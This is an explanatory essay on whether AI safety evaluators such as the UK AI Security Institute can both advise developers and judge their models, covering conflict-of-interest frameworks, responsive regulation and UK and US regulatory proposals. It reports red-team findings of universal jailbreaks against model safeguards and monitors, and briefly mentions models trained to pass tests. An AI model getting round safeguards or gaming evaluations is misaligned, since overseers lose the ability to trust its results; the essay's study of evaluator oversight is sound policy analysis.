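# Can AI safety evaluators both advise developers and judge them?

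## What advising and judging mean for AI safety evaluators

AI safety evaluators are organisations that test advanced AI systems for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards, usually from outside the company that builds them. Many both advise and judge the same company. Advising means telling the developer, before any verdict, how to test, fix or present its system. Judging means issuing a finding that other people rely on or that carries consequences, such as a public rating, a certificate, a refusal or a fine. An evaluator that advises a developer and later judges the same developer or system has a dual role. Supporters of the dual role think an adviser learns things that an outsider would miss. Critics want separate bodies for the two jobs. Others would keep one body but add firewalls, which are rules that separate advisers from judges in staff, files, money or management.

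Advising and judging overlapped when the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, tested the safeguards on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models before their release in 2026. Over several rounds, its testers looked for universal jailbreaks, which are techniques that get a model to break its rules on many prohibited tasks without being redesigned for each one. OpenAI let them see the reasoning of the automated monitor that screens conversations, the exact wording of its policies and the labels its filters assigned in real time, none of which a real attacker would see. According to OpenAI's system card (its published account of safety testing), AISI found universal jailbreaks for hacking tasks in every round, often within hours. AISI reported them, OpenAI changed the system, and AISI tested again. By launch, OpenAI had worked to reproduce and mitigate the specific jailbreaks that AISI had reported.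 AISI expected further testing to find similar ones.

Suppose a minister now asks AISI whether the model is safe to release. AISI is very well placed to answer, since few people outside OpenAI know the weak points so well. But its position is also awkward, because its own reports helped shape the safeguards. OpenAI made the formal decision that the safeguards were sufficient, on the recommendation of an internal advisory group. The UK government's *Introducing the AI Safety Institute* (2023), which set out the institute's role under its earlier name, stated that it was not a regulator, would not aim to designate any system "safe" and would hold no responsibility for release decisions. Still, AISI's expectation of more jailbreaks appeared in a public document, where customers and officials could treat it as a verdict.

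AISI is one of the AI safety institutes, the first of three kinds of evaluator. These are government bodies that test advanced AI, and they include the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Ziosi, Dennis and colleagues (2024) reported in *AISIs' Roles in Domestic and International Governance* that experts at a workshop also saw the institutes as developers of standards and coordinators of outside testers. The second kind is a regulator with a sandbox, which guides a firm through testing a new product under supervision and usually keeps its power to enforce the law against that firm. The third kind is the third-party evaluator, a private organisation, independent of the developer, that tests its models or reviews its safety claims. The dual role is deliberate, at least for the institutes. UK AISI's *How we're working with frontier AI developers to improve model security* gives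 two purposes for its work with developers, informing governments about AI's risks and helping leading developers strengthen their systems.

### How deep the advice goes and how much force the judgement has

The most limited kind of advice is explaining a rule, as when an official tells a company what a standard requires. Commenting on a test plan goes further, because the evaluator starts to shape the evidence. Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that the two institutes gave this sort of advice as well as finding flaws. They gave the company their views on evidence requirements, post-deployment monitoring and where its threat models needed more support.

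Proposing a fix often follows from reporting a flaw, and the two are hard to separate. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how, from May to August 2025, UK AISI repeatedly tested prototype safeguards against biological misuse as OpenAI strengthened them. The teams met about once a week and worked together on specific problems. The collaboration produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, and OpenAI responded to some with engineering changes, to some with changes to policy enforcement, and to others by retraining its filters. UK AISI says that in such work it has "uncovered and helped fix" critical vulnerabilities.

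Evaluators are most involved as advisers when they help build a safeguard. Anthropic worked with the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, on a classifier, a program that sorts conversations to pick out those that might help someone make a nuclear weapon. In *Developing nuclear safeguards for AI through public-private partnership*, Anthropic reports that the classifier already runs on traffic to its Claude models. It says the partnership combined the government's knowledge of the subject with the company's technical skill.

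Judgements vary in force. A private note to the developer is barely a judgement at all, unless the company's board or its insurers rely on it. A public finding can drive away a company's customers. A certificate has more force, since the law may forbid selling a product without one. In the European Union, organisations called notified bodies issue such certificates for many regulated products. The power to stop or reverse a release has the most force. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* reports that, days after Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5, the US government shut down access to it over an alleged jailbreak for hacking. Some acts fall between these levels, such as a government request, which is not an order but which few companies would treat as a mere opinion. OpenAI, for example, began releasing GPT-5.6 with a limited preview for a small group of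 trusted partners because the US government had asked it to.

An evaluator that says it only supplies facts and leaves the judging to others can still be both adviser and judge. If officials or customers rely on the facts it publishes, then its choice of what to publish is a judgement in the sense used here. Buck, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, draws a useful distinction between generating facts and analysing evidence in a post on the forum LessWrong. Generating facts means, for instance, measuring whether a model can help with a cyberattack, while analysing evidence means weighing such facts to reach a conclusion about risk. Buck classes AISI's tests of dangerous capabilities as generating facts, and a review of Anthropic's sabotage risk report by METR, a private evaluator, as analysing evidence. Buck doubts that one organisation should do both, since the skills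 seem so different.

The conflict grows as advice gets deeper and as judgement gets more forceful. With deeper advice, more of the finished system is the evaluator's own work. An official who explained a rule loses nothing by finding that a company broke it, but an engineer who helped design a filter and then finds that it fails has found their own mistake. With more forceful judgement, a lenient verdict does more damage because more people act on it, and the developer has more reason to pressure the evaluator and hide things from it. The conflict disappears if either role is absent, as with a consultant who builds safeguards but never judges them, or an inspector who can close a plant but has never advised its owner. It causes the most trouble when an evaluator both helps build a system and has the power to forbid it.

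Both scales are rough. They only rank the steps, and months of friendly discussion about a test plan may bind an evaluator more tightly than proposing one repair. An evaluator's place on the scales also depends on what counts as one body. The US government helped Anthropic build a safeguard through the NNSA and also cut off access to an Anthropic model. If the government is a single evaluator, it is at the far end of both scales, but if its agencies count separately, it may have no dual role. The two episodes did concern different dangers, nuclear weapons in the first and hacking in the second.

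### Five threats to independence

Accountants were working on this problem before AI evaluators existed. The 2025 edition of their international code of ethics, issued by the International Ethics Standards Board for Accountants (IESBA), sorts what can corrupt a professional's judgement into five categories. All five have counterparts in AI testing.

A self-interest threat exists when a financial or other interest may sway the accountant. The obvious AI case is an auditor who owns shares in the company they audit, which is common enough in a small field to need a rule. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) recommends that lead auditors hold no direct equity in the developer and that everyone else on the audit disclose theirs. It does not recommend a wider ban because excluding everyone with a stake could leave too few qualified people.

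The self-review threat is the closest to the dual role. IESBA defines it as the danger that accountants will not properly evaluate an earlier judgement or piece of work, whether their own or a colleague's, when they rely on it for a new judgement. AISI faced this threat in its 2025 testing of OpenAI's biological safeguards. After months of finding flaws and seeing OpenAI repair them, AISI judged that the safeguards had become substantially stronger. That may well be right, since OpenAI reported that, by the end, finding a universal attack took sophisticated techniques and set off so many warnings that a real attacker would probably lose the account. But AISI was assessing changes that its own reports had prompted, and the public learned its view from OpenAI's website. Because the definition also covers colleagues' work, having someone else in the same office make the final judgement does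 not by itself remove the threat.

Advocacy means promoting a client's position to the point where objectivity suffers. CAISI is part of the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), which describes the centre's scientists as protecting American AI innovations and assisting American developers. That mission gives the scientists a reason to dislike adverse findings about American models, though the description doesn't show that CAISI has ever softened one.

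Familiarity is harder to assess, because evaluators and developers both regard it as a strength. OpenAI explains in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the four private firms that tried to jailbreak the model had longstanding relationships with the company, and that repeated work lets testers learn OpenAI's policies and refine their attacks. The four firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria for severity. A reader cannot tell from this result whether the safeguards were strong or the testers had become used to them. People also bring familiarity with them when they change jobs. UK AISI could hardly recruit the expertise it needs outside AI developers, and it lists a vice-chair who used to lead OpenAI's governance team and a research director who came from Google DeepMind.

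The intimidation threat is real or perceived pressure that deters someone from acting objectively. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) notes that developers decide who gets access to their models and in what form, and that researchers who probe those models risk losing access or facing legal threats. A commenter on Buck's post compared the assessor to a child whose sibling confides everything on the condition that the child never tells their parents. Buck agreed that the tension was concerning but said Redwood mostly escapes it, because losing its official relationships with developers would be unwelcome but the organisation would survive.

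Advising increases some of these threats more than others. It creates the self-review threat, deepens familiarity, and gives an evaluator more to lose if the developer stops working with it. Owning shares or having a patriotic mission can bias an evaluator even if it has never given advice.

IESBA's code lets accountants accept a threat if a reasonable and informed outsider would conclude that they still meet the code's principles. Otherwise, they must remove the circumstances that create the threat, apply safeguards that reduce it to an acceptable level, or decline the work. The three positions on AI evaluators resemble these options. People who favour one body for both jobs think the threat is tolerable or outweighed by the benefits. Those who favour firewalls rely on safeguards, and those who want separate bodies would remove the circumstances that create the threat. *Can AI be Auditable?*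 (2025) leans towards separate bodies. It calls the double function of auditor and consultant a serious conflict of interest that may erode public trust, but it asserts this harm without measuring it.

The outsider in IESBA's test also matters because the code requires accountants to be independent in appearance as well as in mind. Independence in appearance means avoiding circumstances that would lead an informed observer to doubt the accountant. An evaluator could be scrupulous in every verdict and still fail to appear independent, and then its favourable findings would not reassure people.

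### Capture and payment are different problems

Critics of evaluators often confuse the dual role with two other concerns. One is regulatory capture, in which a public authority comes to serve the industry it oversees instead of the public. Capture can happen without any advising, through lobbying or through officials who hope for jobs in the industry. An authority can also advise a company and later fine it without being captured. Long advisory relationships may well make capture more likely, but that causal claim needs its own evidence.

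The other complaint is about money. AISI receives £66 million a year in public funding, so its dual role does not depend on fees from developers. A private auditor, by contrast, may depend on a developer's fees while offering no advice. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* (2026) separates self-review from financial dependence in its scale of independence for auditors of AI agents. Self-review is at the bottom. Next comes a second team in the same reporting line, then a separate organisation that the audited company pays, which is how most third-party audits of algorithms now work. At the top is an auditor whom someone other than that company appoints and pays, with enforceable rights of access. The distinction matters for remedies because an auditor whose fees were paid by a government would no longer fear losing a client, but would have just as much reason to think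 well of its own advice.

### A model of finding and reporting

Whether the dual role does more harm than good depends on two quantities, which also come from accounting. Rajgopal, Srinivasan and Zheng, in *Measuring Audit Quality*, give one of the two most cited definitions of a good audit, from the economist Linda DeAngelo in 1981: the joint probability that an auditor both discovers a breach in the client's accounting system and reports it. Applied to AI, the finding rate is the share of a system's real hazards that an evaluator discovers. The reporting rate is the share of discovered hazards that the evaluator counts against the developer in its verdict. The number that count is then

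hazards counted = total hazards × finding rate × reporting rate.

Suppose, for illustration, that a system has 100 hazards. A judge that has never advised the developer finds 50 of them and reports 95% of those, or 47.5. A judge that has also advised the developer finds 80, because the developer confides in it. If this second judge were just as strict, it would report 76 hazards. If it reported only half of what it found, it would report 40, and the public would be better off with the first judge. The break-even reporting rate is 47.5 divided by 80, or about 59%, so on these numbers the second judge can be a good deal more lenient than the first and still report more hazards.

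That margin comes almost entirely from the assumption about confiding. If the developer tells its adviser little that a stranger would not have found, there is hardly any room for leniency:

| Hazards found by the judge who also advised (of 100) | Reporting rate needed to match the judge who never advised |
|---|---|
| 55 | 86% |
| 60 | 79% |
| 70 | 68% |
| 80 | 59% |
| 90 | 53% |

The model treats all hazards as equal, which makes the dual role look better than it is if the adviser tends to pass over the worst ones. It also assumes that advising can only raise the finding rate, but someone who helped design a safeguard may share its designers' blind spots. *Who Audits Whom, on What Substrate, with What Evidence?* raises a similar worry about AI auditors that run on the same underlying model as the system they audit, since the two will tend to miss the same faults. The same arithmetic applies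 to people. If a developer and an evaluator each miss 20% of faults, 4% get past both when their misses are independent, and 12% when their misses have a correlation of 0.5.

When a developer fixes a hazard that its adviser found, the system becomes safer even if the verdict never mentions the hazard. A low reporting rate therefore does less harm where the fixes are good, but somebody has to check that they are. When AISI tested GPT-5.5, an earlier OpenAI model, it found a universal jailbreak that worked on every malicious hacking query OpenAI had supplied. Digital Watch's *GPT-5.5 ranks among strongest models in UK cyber evaluation* reports that OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but that AISI could not verify the final version. With GPT-5.6, OpenAI worked to fix the specific weaknesses AISI had reported, but AISI still said it expected that there were more like them.

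The finding and reporting rates may also depend on each other. A developer chooses whether to show an evaluator its monitor's reasoning, and that choice will depend on what it expects the evaluator to do with the results. If it expects strict reporting, it may share less, and the number of hazards found in the example would fall from 80 towards 50. A single body might then never achieve both a finding rate of 80% and a reporting rate of 95%, though splitting advising and judging between two bodies would change the calculation again. How strongly one rate affects the other is an empirical question, and company audit, bank supervision, medicines regulation and data protection have had longer than AI to produce evidence on it.

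## The view that one body should do both

The case for letting one body advise AI developers and judge them has five premises. Developers know more about their systems than outsiders do, and they share more of what they know with someone who helps them. People who have worked inside a system judge it better than people who haven't. Capable evaluators are too few to staff two bodies. And developers ignore advice from a body that has no power over them. If all of this is true, splitting the roles leaves the judge knowing too little and lets developers ignore the adviser.

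Each premise is a claim about how people and companies behave, so evidence can support or weaken it. The conclusion also depends on a value judgement about how much bias the public should accept in return for better-informed verdicts.

### What a helper learns

Few people dispute that developers know more than evaluators do. The Tony Blair Institute's *Getting the UK’s Legislative Strategy for AI Right* lists this imbalance among the reasons an AI law would be hard to enforce. A law could force developers to hand over information, but inspectors would have to know what to ask for. Evaluators also know things that developers don't. AISI kept finding jailbreaks in OpenAI's safeguards that OpenAI had missed, which suggests that the two sides learn most by pooling what they know.

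Evidence from older industries supports the idea that people confide in a helper. In *Responsive Regulation* (1992), Ayres and Braithwaite drew on Braithwaite's years of fieldwork with inspectors and managers of coal mines, nursing homes and drug companies. They report that inspectors who act as tough enforcers get little information, while friendly ones learn enough to be tough later. Mine safety directors and directors of nursing would take an inspector aside, describe a danger that head office had called too expensive to fix, and point out the files that documented it. They wanted the inspector to insist on the fix so that head office would pay for it.

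A safety researcher at an AI company who has lost an argument about a launch date might well do the same. But those employees were going behind their employer's back, so the fieldwork is much weaker evidence that a company's leaders would disclose a flaw voluntarily. A company that notices the leaks can also decide who talks to the evaluator.

Supporters claim that insiders judge better because an evaluator who has worked with a developer for a year knows how its filters fit together and whether the company repairs flaws promptly or argues over every one. Ayres and Braithwaite borrow the maxim "Forgive but never forget" from the political theorist Robert Goodin to argue that a regulator should drop old grudges but keep what it learned about whom to trust. Critics answer that closeness also creates the self-review and familiarity threats, so the insider sees more problems but is less troubled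 by them. Supporters can reply that outsiders also make mistakes, out of ignorance, and that nobody should assume the insider's mistakes are worse. Company audits and bank supervision offer some evidence on whose mistakes are worse.

### Responsive regulation and the need for power

Advice without power sometimes works. OpenAI acted on the flaws that AISI reported, although AISI could not have ordered it to. Supporters of the dual role doubt that such cooperation would continue if a repair threatened a launch. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by the House of Commons Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, warns that voluntary cooperation does not guarantee access to new models, or action when public and company assessments of safety differ.

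AISI has already lost access to new models once. In *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) recount that in September 2026 the White House asked the leading developers to withhold new models from AISI until American agencies had reviewed them. AISI regained access after 17 days. A legal right to test models might not have prevented this, because it would have conflicted with the American government's wishes, and the committee itself notes that most of the leading developers are outside Britain's jurisdiction.

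Responsive regulation, the theory Ayres and Braithwaite set out in their book, best explains why advice and power belong together. They were trying to settle a long dispute between people who thought companies obey only when they fear punishment and people who thought persuasion was enough. Both sides could cite supporting cases. Braithwaite later attributed the theory's influence to a similar observation, quoted in *Responsive regulation (2)* (2020), that punishment sometimes works and sometimes backfires, and so does persuasion.

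Their answer starts from the game-theory strategy tit-for-tat. The political scientist John Scholz had modelled regulation as a repeated prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side gains in any single round by exploiting the other, but both do better over time if they cooperate. Under tit-for-tat, the regulator cooperates until the company cheats, then punishes it until it reforms, then forgives it and cooperates again. Scholz assumed that companies care only about money. Braithwaite's fieldwork had convinced him that many managers also want to do the right thing, and that treating them as crooks destroys their goodwill. Tit-for-tat suits both these managers and those who care only about money, because the regulator starts by trusting everyone and stops trusting those who take advantage.

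The two authors then replaced the single punishment with a series of increasingly severe ones, which they drew as a pyramid. Persuasion is the wide base, because most of the work happens there. Above it, in their example, are a warning letter, a civil fine, criminal prosecution, temporary suspension of a licence and, at the top, its permanent loss.

The steps in between matter because a regulator whose only penalty is revoking the licence can hardly ever use it. Closing a company over a modest offence is politically impossible, and the company knows this, so it doesn't take the threat seriously. Smaller penalties also discourage delay. Without them, a company that expects to negotiate gains by putting off compliance, whereas on the pyramid the penalties increase as it stalls.

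### A developer's way up the pyramid

Suppose Britain had made AISI a regulator and required developers to stop their models from helping anyone make a biological weapon. AISI tests a new model and finds a universal jailbreak. It begins at the base by showing the developer the attack, suggesting a repair and agreeing a date for a second test. This is close to what AISI already does. If the repair holds, the matter ends without a penalty.

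If the second test shows that the developer has done very little, AISI sends a warning letter that states the legal duty, the failure and the deadline. If the developer misses the deadline, AISI fines it. A developer that pays the fine and carries on, treating it as a cost of business, faces prosecution. If that fails too, AISI suspends the licence, and the model goes offline until the developer has fixed the safeguard. AISI revokes the licence permanently only if no other penalty deters the developer. Ayres and Braithwaite thought such companies rare but dangerous, and wanted regulators to be able to disable them. The developer can stop the escalation at any stage by repairing the safeguard, and AISI then goes back to persuading.

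Parts of this approach fit AI badly. A model that can help with a biological weapon may do harm while the regulator is still trying to persuade its developer, and nobody can recall a model once its developer has published its weights, the numbers that make it run. For dangers like these, a regulator would have to suspend first and persuade afterwards. Ayres and Braithwaite concede that starting with persuasion fails when a company that cares only about profit deals with the regulator just once, and a company needs to decide only once to release a dangerous model's weights. But they also thought persuasion especially useful where technology changes faster than detailed rules can follow, as it does in AI.

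The evidence for the top of the pyramid is also thin. In a study of 96 Australian regulators, Braithwaite and colleagues found a group of agencies that had enormous powers, such as closing a broadcaster or halting an oil rig, but hardly ever used them. Ayres and Braithwaite call these agencies the "benign big guns" and suggest that they can be gentle because the penalties they can threaten are so large, but say the data could not show whether they achieved their goals any better than other agencies.

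### One body or several linked ones

The pyramid seems to call for a single body because persuasion works best when the persuader can credibly threaten harsher action, and because the decision to escalate depends on how the developer behaved earlier. An official who attended the meetings knows whether the developer missed a deadline through bad faith or bad luck. If the adviser has to refer the case to another agency, some of that knowledge is lost, and the adviser's threat is only as credible as the other agency's willingness to act.

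Still, the theory does not strictly require one body. Even in the original pyramid, a court rather than the inspector decides a criminal prosecution. *Responsive regulation*, Braithwaite's account of how his ideas developed, describes a later version for poor countries whose regulators were too weak to escalate against powerful corporations. In that version, the pressure comes from a network. A British institute facing American companies may be in a similar position. The theory does require that the adviser's knowledge reach whoever can punish, and that the developer know it will. An adviser who can refer a case for punishment is no longer only an adviser, because the referral is a finding with consequences.

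### Proposals to give AI testers power

The most direct proposal for AISI comes from ControlAI, a non-profit that campaigns against the development of superintelligent AI. ControlAI's *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems* would turn AISI into an independent regulator under the UK's technology department, because AI companies' commitments are voluntary. Developers would need a licence to train any model using more than 10^25 computing operations. Large data centres would need a second kind of licence, and companies that build applications on a licensed model would need a third. The regulator would ban certain capabilities outright, including AI systems that improve other AI systems, and its board could order a model shut down. In a version written for every country with an AI safety institute, ControlAI adds that the regulator could delete a developer's systems and pursue criminal action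 against the developer. For the United States, ControlAI wants a renamed institute to become an independent agency outside the Department of Commerce.

These papers propose giving the body that tests models power over their developers. They don't discuss whether it should keep helping those developers fix their safeguards, so they support the dual role only if AISI's present work continues alongside the new powers. The British plan also has too few steps by the standards of responsive regulation, since it lists licences, bans and shutdowns but no fines.

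ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill*, a draft law from 2026, has a fuller range of sanctions: civil penalties, suspension notices, fines of up to 10% of worldwide turnover and prison. It gives the powers to the Home Secretary and does not name AISI, but the Home Secretary could delegate enforcement to a public authority, which might be AISI.

If AISI did this, it would have to work quite differently. The bill would let inspectors demand access to any AI system, test it without the developer watching, and forbid the developer to keep the detailed results. That would help protect the tests from developers who might train models to pass them, but it would also remove most of what makes AISI useful as an adviser. Its work with OpenAI depended on telling the company exactly what had gone wrong.

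The bill is unlikely to pass. The Labour MP Alex Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, and such bills very rarely become law, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Figueiredo's *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that the government will not support the bill but is considering narrower measures. In October 2025, a member of the House of Lords asked whether AISI would get binding regulatory functions. The minister replied that existing regulators should oversee most AI systems at the point of use (Parallel Parliament, *AI Security Institute*, 2025).

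Other proposals put the power to stop a model somewhere else. Roll Call's *AI companies would need ‘kill switch’ under new bipartisan bill* (2026) describes a US plan to let the Department of Homeland Security order a model shut down in certain emergencies, whereas CAISI, the government's main tester, is in the Department of Commerce. The House of Commons committee counts the lack of a power to halt deployment among ten gaps in British law, but it wants a government that answers to Parliament to decide what risk is acceptable, with scientists informing those decisions.

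*Tony Blair Institute AI safety work*, a forum post about an earlier plan for a national laboratory called Sentinel, comes closest to arguing for combining the roles in AI. Sentinel would research and test safe AI and serve as the "brain" of a regulator. The institute reasoned that controlling AI will probably remain a research problem, so regulators and researchers must work unusually closely together. This supports a close link between them, which a single body would provide, but two cooperating bodies might provide it too.

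### Would a developer confide in a body that can punish it?

The most serious difficulty for the dual role is that the power to punish, which makes a developer take advice, may also make it withhold information. Ayres and Braithwaite more or less admit that a friendly inspector gathers evidence for later punishment, and company lawyers can see this too. They reply that fear also makes people talk, because those who cooperate expect to be punished last. People would have no such reason to cooperate with an agency that never punished anyone.

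Both effects are plausible, and a little arithmetic shows when each should win. Say that a developer has discovered a flaw in its own model. If it cares only about money, it does better to admit the flaw when

penalty for an admitted flaw − value of the evaluator's help < chance of discovery × penalty for a hidden flaw.

Suppose a developer that admits a flaw is fined £5 million but receives help worth £2 million, and the evaluator has a 30% chance of finding the flaw anyway. The penalty for hiding the flaw must then exceed £10 million for the developer to be better off admitting it. If the chance of discovery is only 10%, the penalty must exceed £30 million. If the evaluator waives the fine for developers that admit flaws, the developer gains by admitting the flaw however small the chance of discovery.

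So a regulator that wants candour should punish developers for hiding problems but not for reporting them. ControlAI's bill would require the Home Secretary to set up a self-reporting scheme of this sort, so that fear of prosecution would not deter people who had taken the required precautions from reporting accidental results.

But forgiveness won't always persuade a developer to admit a flaw. Suppose that admitting it would delay the launch, at a cost of £100 million. With the same help and a 30% chance of discovery, the penalty for hiding the flaw would now have to exceed about £327 million. An evaluator that promises not to fine a developer for confessing still can't responsibly promise to allow the release of a dangerous model. Under ControlAI's bill, the Home Secretary could order a developer to stop even if the developer had broken no rule. The power to stop a launch therefore gives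 a developer more reason to hide a flaw than any other power does.

Moving that power to a separate judge would help only if the adviser kept the developer's secrets from the judge, because otherwise the developer would have the same reason for silence as before. If the adviser passed on nothing, the developer might speak freely, but the judge could approve a model that the adviser knew to be dangerous.

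The arithmetic probably overstates how secretive developers are. Ayres and Braithwaite cite an estimate by Chester Bowles, who worked at the US Office of Price Administration during the Second World War, that 20% of firms would obey any rule and 5% would try to evade it. The other 75% would probably obey as long as the threat to punish the 5% was credible. These numbers are one official's impression of wartime price controls, and a handful of AI developers may not divide the same way. Data-protection and financial regulators have run sandboxes for companies they could also fine, and their experience is a better guide to whether firms confide in regulators that can punish them.

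### Too few people for two bodies

The most practical of the five arguments is that talent is scarce. AISI, then called the AI Safety Institute, reported after its first year that building its sets of tests had taken thousands of hours, and that it had used them on 16 models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri call its technical staff its most critical asset, and note that it offers them lower salaries than the private sector does. A second public body would have to compete for the same people. Without its own experts, it would rely on the first body's findings, so the body that advises developers would in effect still be judging them.

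The shortage of technical staff can also be a reason to leave AISI as it is. Cavanaugh and Camilleri warn against overstretching them, and ControlAI's plan would have AISI license data centres and application builders as well as the companies that train the largest models. Much of that work is for lawyers and investigators, whom a separate regulator could hire without taking anyone from AISI. But scientists would still have to prepare evidence and defend it against appeals, which would leave them less time for testing. Ayres and Braithwaite made a similar point about mining inspectors, who spend more time in court than in mines if they punish too readily.

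A second team of testers could also start with Inspect, the testing software that AISI has published and that several national institutes and independent evaluators already use. That would save some of those thousands of hours, but the team would still need people who can invent new attacks. Cavanaugh and Camilleri put the number of jobs in the British AI assurance industry, the firms and organisations that check AI systems, at 12,500. Far fewer of the people in those jobs could test a frontier model, though it is unclear how many, and the talent argument depends on that number. The argument also weakens as more people learn the work, so it is a better reason for combining the roles now than for making the combination permanent in law.

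## The view that advisers and judges should be separate bodies

People who want separate bodies to advise and judge AI developers make two arguments. The first is that evaluators who advised on a developer's repairs may be biased when judging them, which is known as the self-review threat, so somebody with no stake in the repairs should decide whether they work. The second is that advisers need developers' cooperation, which they could lose if they also acted as judges. AISI relies on companies' goodwill to see their models, as Cavanaugh and Camilleri point out, and developers might let it see much less if it could fine them or block a launch.

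Both arguments lead to two separate bodies, but they differ on what the adviser should share with the judge. If the aim is to prevent biased verdicts, the adviser can share its whole file, which makes the judge better informed and no less detached. But an adviser that needs developers to keep cooperating has to withhold some of the file so that they will still confide in it. AISI currently gives advice and publishes findings but has no power to punish. People who worry about bias already see a problem with this arrangement, while those who worry about cooperation can accept it.

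### The case for keeping AISI out of regulation

In September 2024 the British government was drafting an AI bill. Press reports suggested the bill would make companies' voluntary safety commitments binding and turn AISI into an arm's-length body, with some independence from ministers. The Tony Blair Institute brought together people from industry, academia and civil society to write a paper on the bill. They wanted AISI to have a legal basis and freedom from political control, but not to become a regulator, because that would undermine the trust its work with industry depended on.

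The paper compares AISI to NIST in the United States and the National Physical Laboratory in Britain, which are respected for their technical skill and do not regulate anyone. The comparison is only partly reassuring. A manufacturer usually wants to know if its instrument gives false readings, and the laboratory's report does it little harm. An AI developer also wants to hear about its flaws, but a finding that its model helps people make weapons could prevent a launch. The paper's other example is a closer comparison, in which the National Data Guardian issues guidance on health data and a separate body, the Information Commissioner's Office, has the regulatory powers.

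AISI would still do some judging under this plan, but its judgements would have limited force. It could test models and assess developers' safety practices where that advanced the science, though the paper expects private firms to do much of the routine assessment using standards that AISI helped to write. The paper also accepts that Britain may eventually need a new regulator for the most advanced AI. The contributors disagreed about how soon, and one option was to give ministers interim powers.

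The paper recommends that AISI share information with existing regulators, partly to help them hold developers to account for breaking their safety commitments. This is in tension with the argument about trust, because developers might fear such sharing nearly as much as a fine from AISI itself. The paper would limit sharing to clearly defined purposes and protect trade secrets, but how far that reassured developers would depend on how narrow the purposes were.

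### A regulator alongside AISI

The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee took a similar view of AISI in November 2026 but wanted the regulator created sooner. It had questioned former employees of OpenAI and Anthropic who left over safety concerns, then representatives of four developers, then AISI, according to the committee's *House of Commons Committee opens major new inquiry into AI security risks* (2026). In *Guardrails for growth*, the committee calls for a regulator separate from AISI, with the power to halt the training and deployment of models.

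The committee credits AISI's success to voluntary cooperation and access to talent, and wants to protect and strengthen both, which is the argument for protecting the adviser. But it also thinks cooperation has reached its limits. The gaps it lists in British law include the lack of independent checks on developers' safety claims and of any duty to produce evidence of safety before release. The case in its summary is about power, and it says little there about whether AISI's advice might bias its verdicts.

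In the House of Lords in June 2026, a peer said that AISI had found ways around the safeguards on Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos models before their launch, including weaknesses that might let someone extract instructions for producing dangerous substances, and that Anthropic had launched them anyway. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* records that the minister confirmed AISI had tested both models. The peer wanted AISI itself to have the power to delay or prevent a launch, which is close to what ControlAI proposes. But a separate regulator with that power could have acted on the same findings, provided that AISI passed them on in time. The episode is therefore a good argument for giving someone the power to stop a launch, but only weak support for choosing AISI.

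Parliament's Joint Committee on Human Rights, chaired by Alex Sobel, the MP who introduced ControlAI's bill, had asked for a new regulator two months earlier, for quite different reasons. Its report, *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026), deals with harms such as sexualised deepfakes, the profiling of prisoners and facial recognition without consent, and criticises the lack of a single body to coordinate the many regulators involved. A regulator for those harms would need experts in discrimination and privacy law far more than people who can jailbreak a model, so AISI would be an odd place to put it, regardless of any concerns about bias or trust.

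The nearest thing to a government reply came on 30 November, when Liam Byrne, who chairs the business committee, questioned the Prime Minister, Andy Burnham. According to the transcript in Byrne's *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham* (2026), Burnham set out four principles: human control, transparency, independent verification and the use of AI for good. Byrne said they echoed the committee's report. Under the verification principle, independent experts would check whether developers were managing risks well, and Burnham suggested that they might be "embedded within the AI labs". Experts working inside a lab would see a great deal, but they would also be exposed to the familiarity threat every day, so this version of independence is quite different from the committee's.

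The government's earlier statements had left its options open. In January 2025 it agreed that AI needed its own legislation and promised to consult on binding rules for companies developing the most powerful models, according to SCL's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report* (2025). In April 2026 the minister Kanishka Narayan said AISI's role was to build up evidence to inform government decisions, in an answer published in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). That role would suit an adviser to a separate regulator. But in his September letter to Byrne, Narayan (2026) promised only to keep considering the full range of possible interventions.

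### An American standards body

In the United States, the most prominent plan would put testing and approval in one new organisation. On 14 July 2026 Demis Hassabis, a founder of Google DeepMind, proposed a Frontier AI Standards Body modelled on the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). Brokerage firms pay for FINRA, which oversees them under the supervision of a government agency, the Securities and Exchange Commission. AI companies would submit their models up to thirty days before release, and the new body would test them for dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and deception. Companies would take part voluntarily at first, but once the process had been shown to work, they would have to take part to release a model in the country.

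Bloomberg reported three days later that the White House was reviewing a proposal based on FINRA, developed with the involvement of the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent. On 23 July, while the plan was under review, three policy researchers responded to it in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. One of them, Elham Tabassi, had been the chief AI adviser at NIST, and another, Vinh Nguyen, had held the equivalent post at the National Security Agency.

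The testing body Hassabis proposes could easily end up both advising developers and judging them. If its testers found a flaw in the first week, the developer would want to know how to fix it and have the fix tested before the thirty days ran out. AISI and OpenAI have worked together in this way, but once review became a condition of release, the testers would be judging their own advice, and the developer's access to the whole American market would depend on their decision.

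The three researchers think an organisation like FINRA could work, but they would separate the structure and funding of three of its functions from the start. The first is writing the specifications that define "safe" and "tested", with funding entirely from outside the industry. The second is building shared testing tools, which AI companies could finance through an engineering organisation such as MLCommons. The third is using those tools to evaluate AI systems against the specifications.

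Funding is one of their main reasons. They compare a body that AI companies fund to the credit-rating agencies, which took fees from the companies whose debts they rated and lost the public's trust in the 2008 financial crisis. FINRA tries to limit this danger by having more public governors than industry ones, but the researchers report concern that the public governors' interests shift over time. They also doubt that governments in Brussels, London, Seoul or Tokyo would accept an industry-funded American body as an arbiter of international standards.

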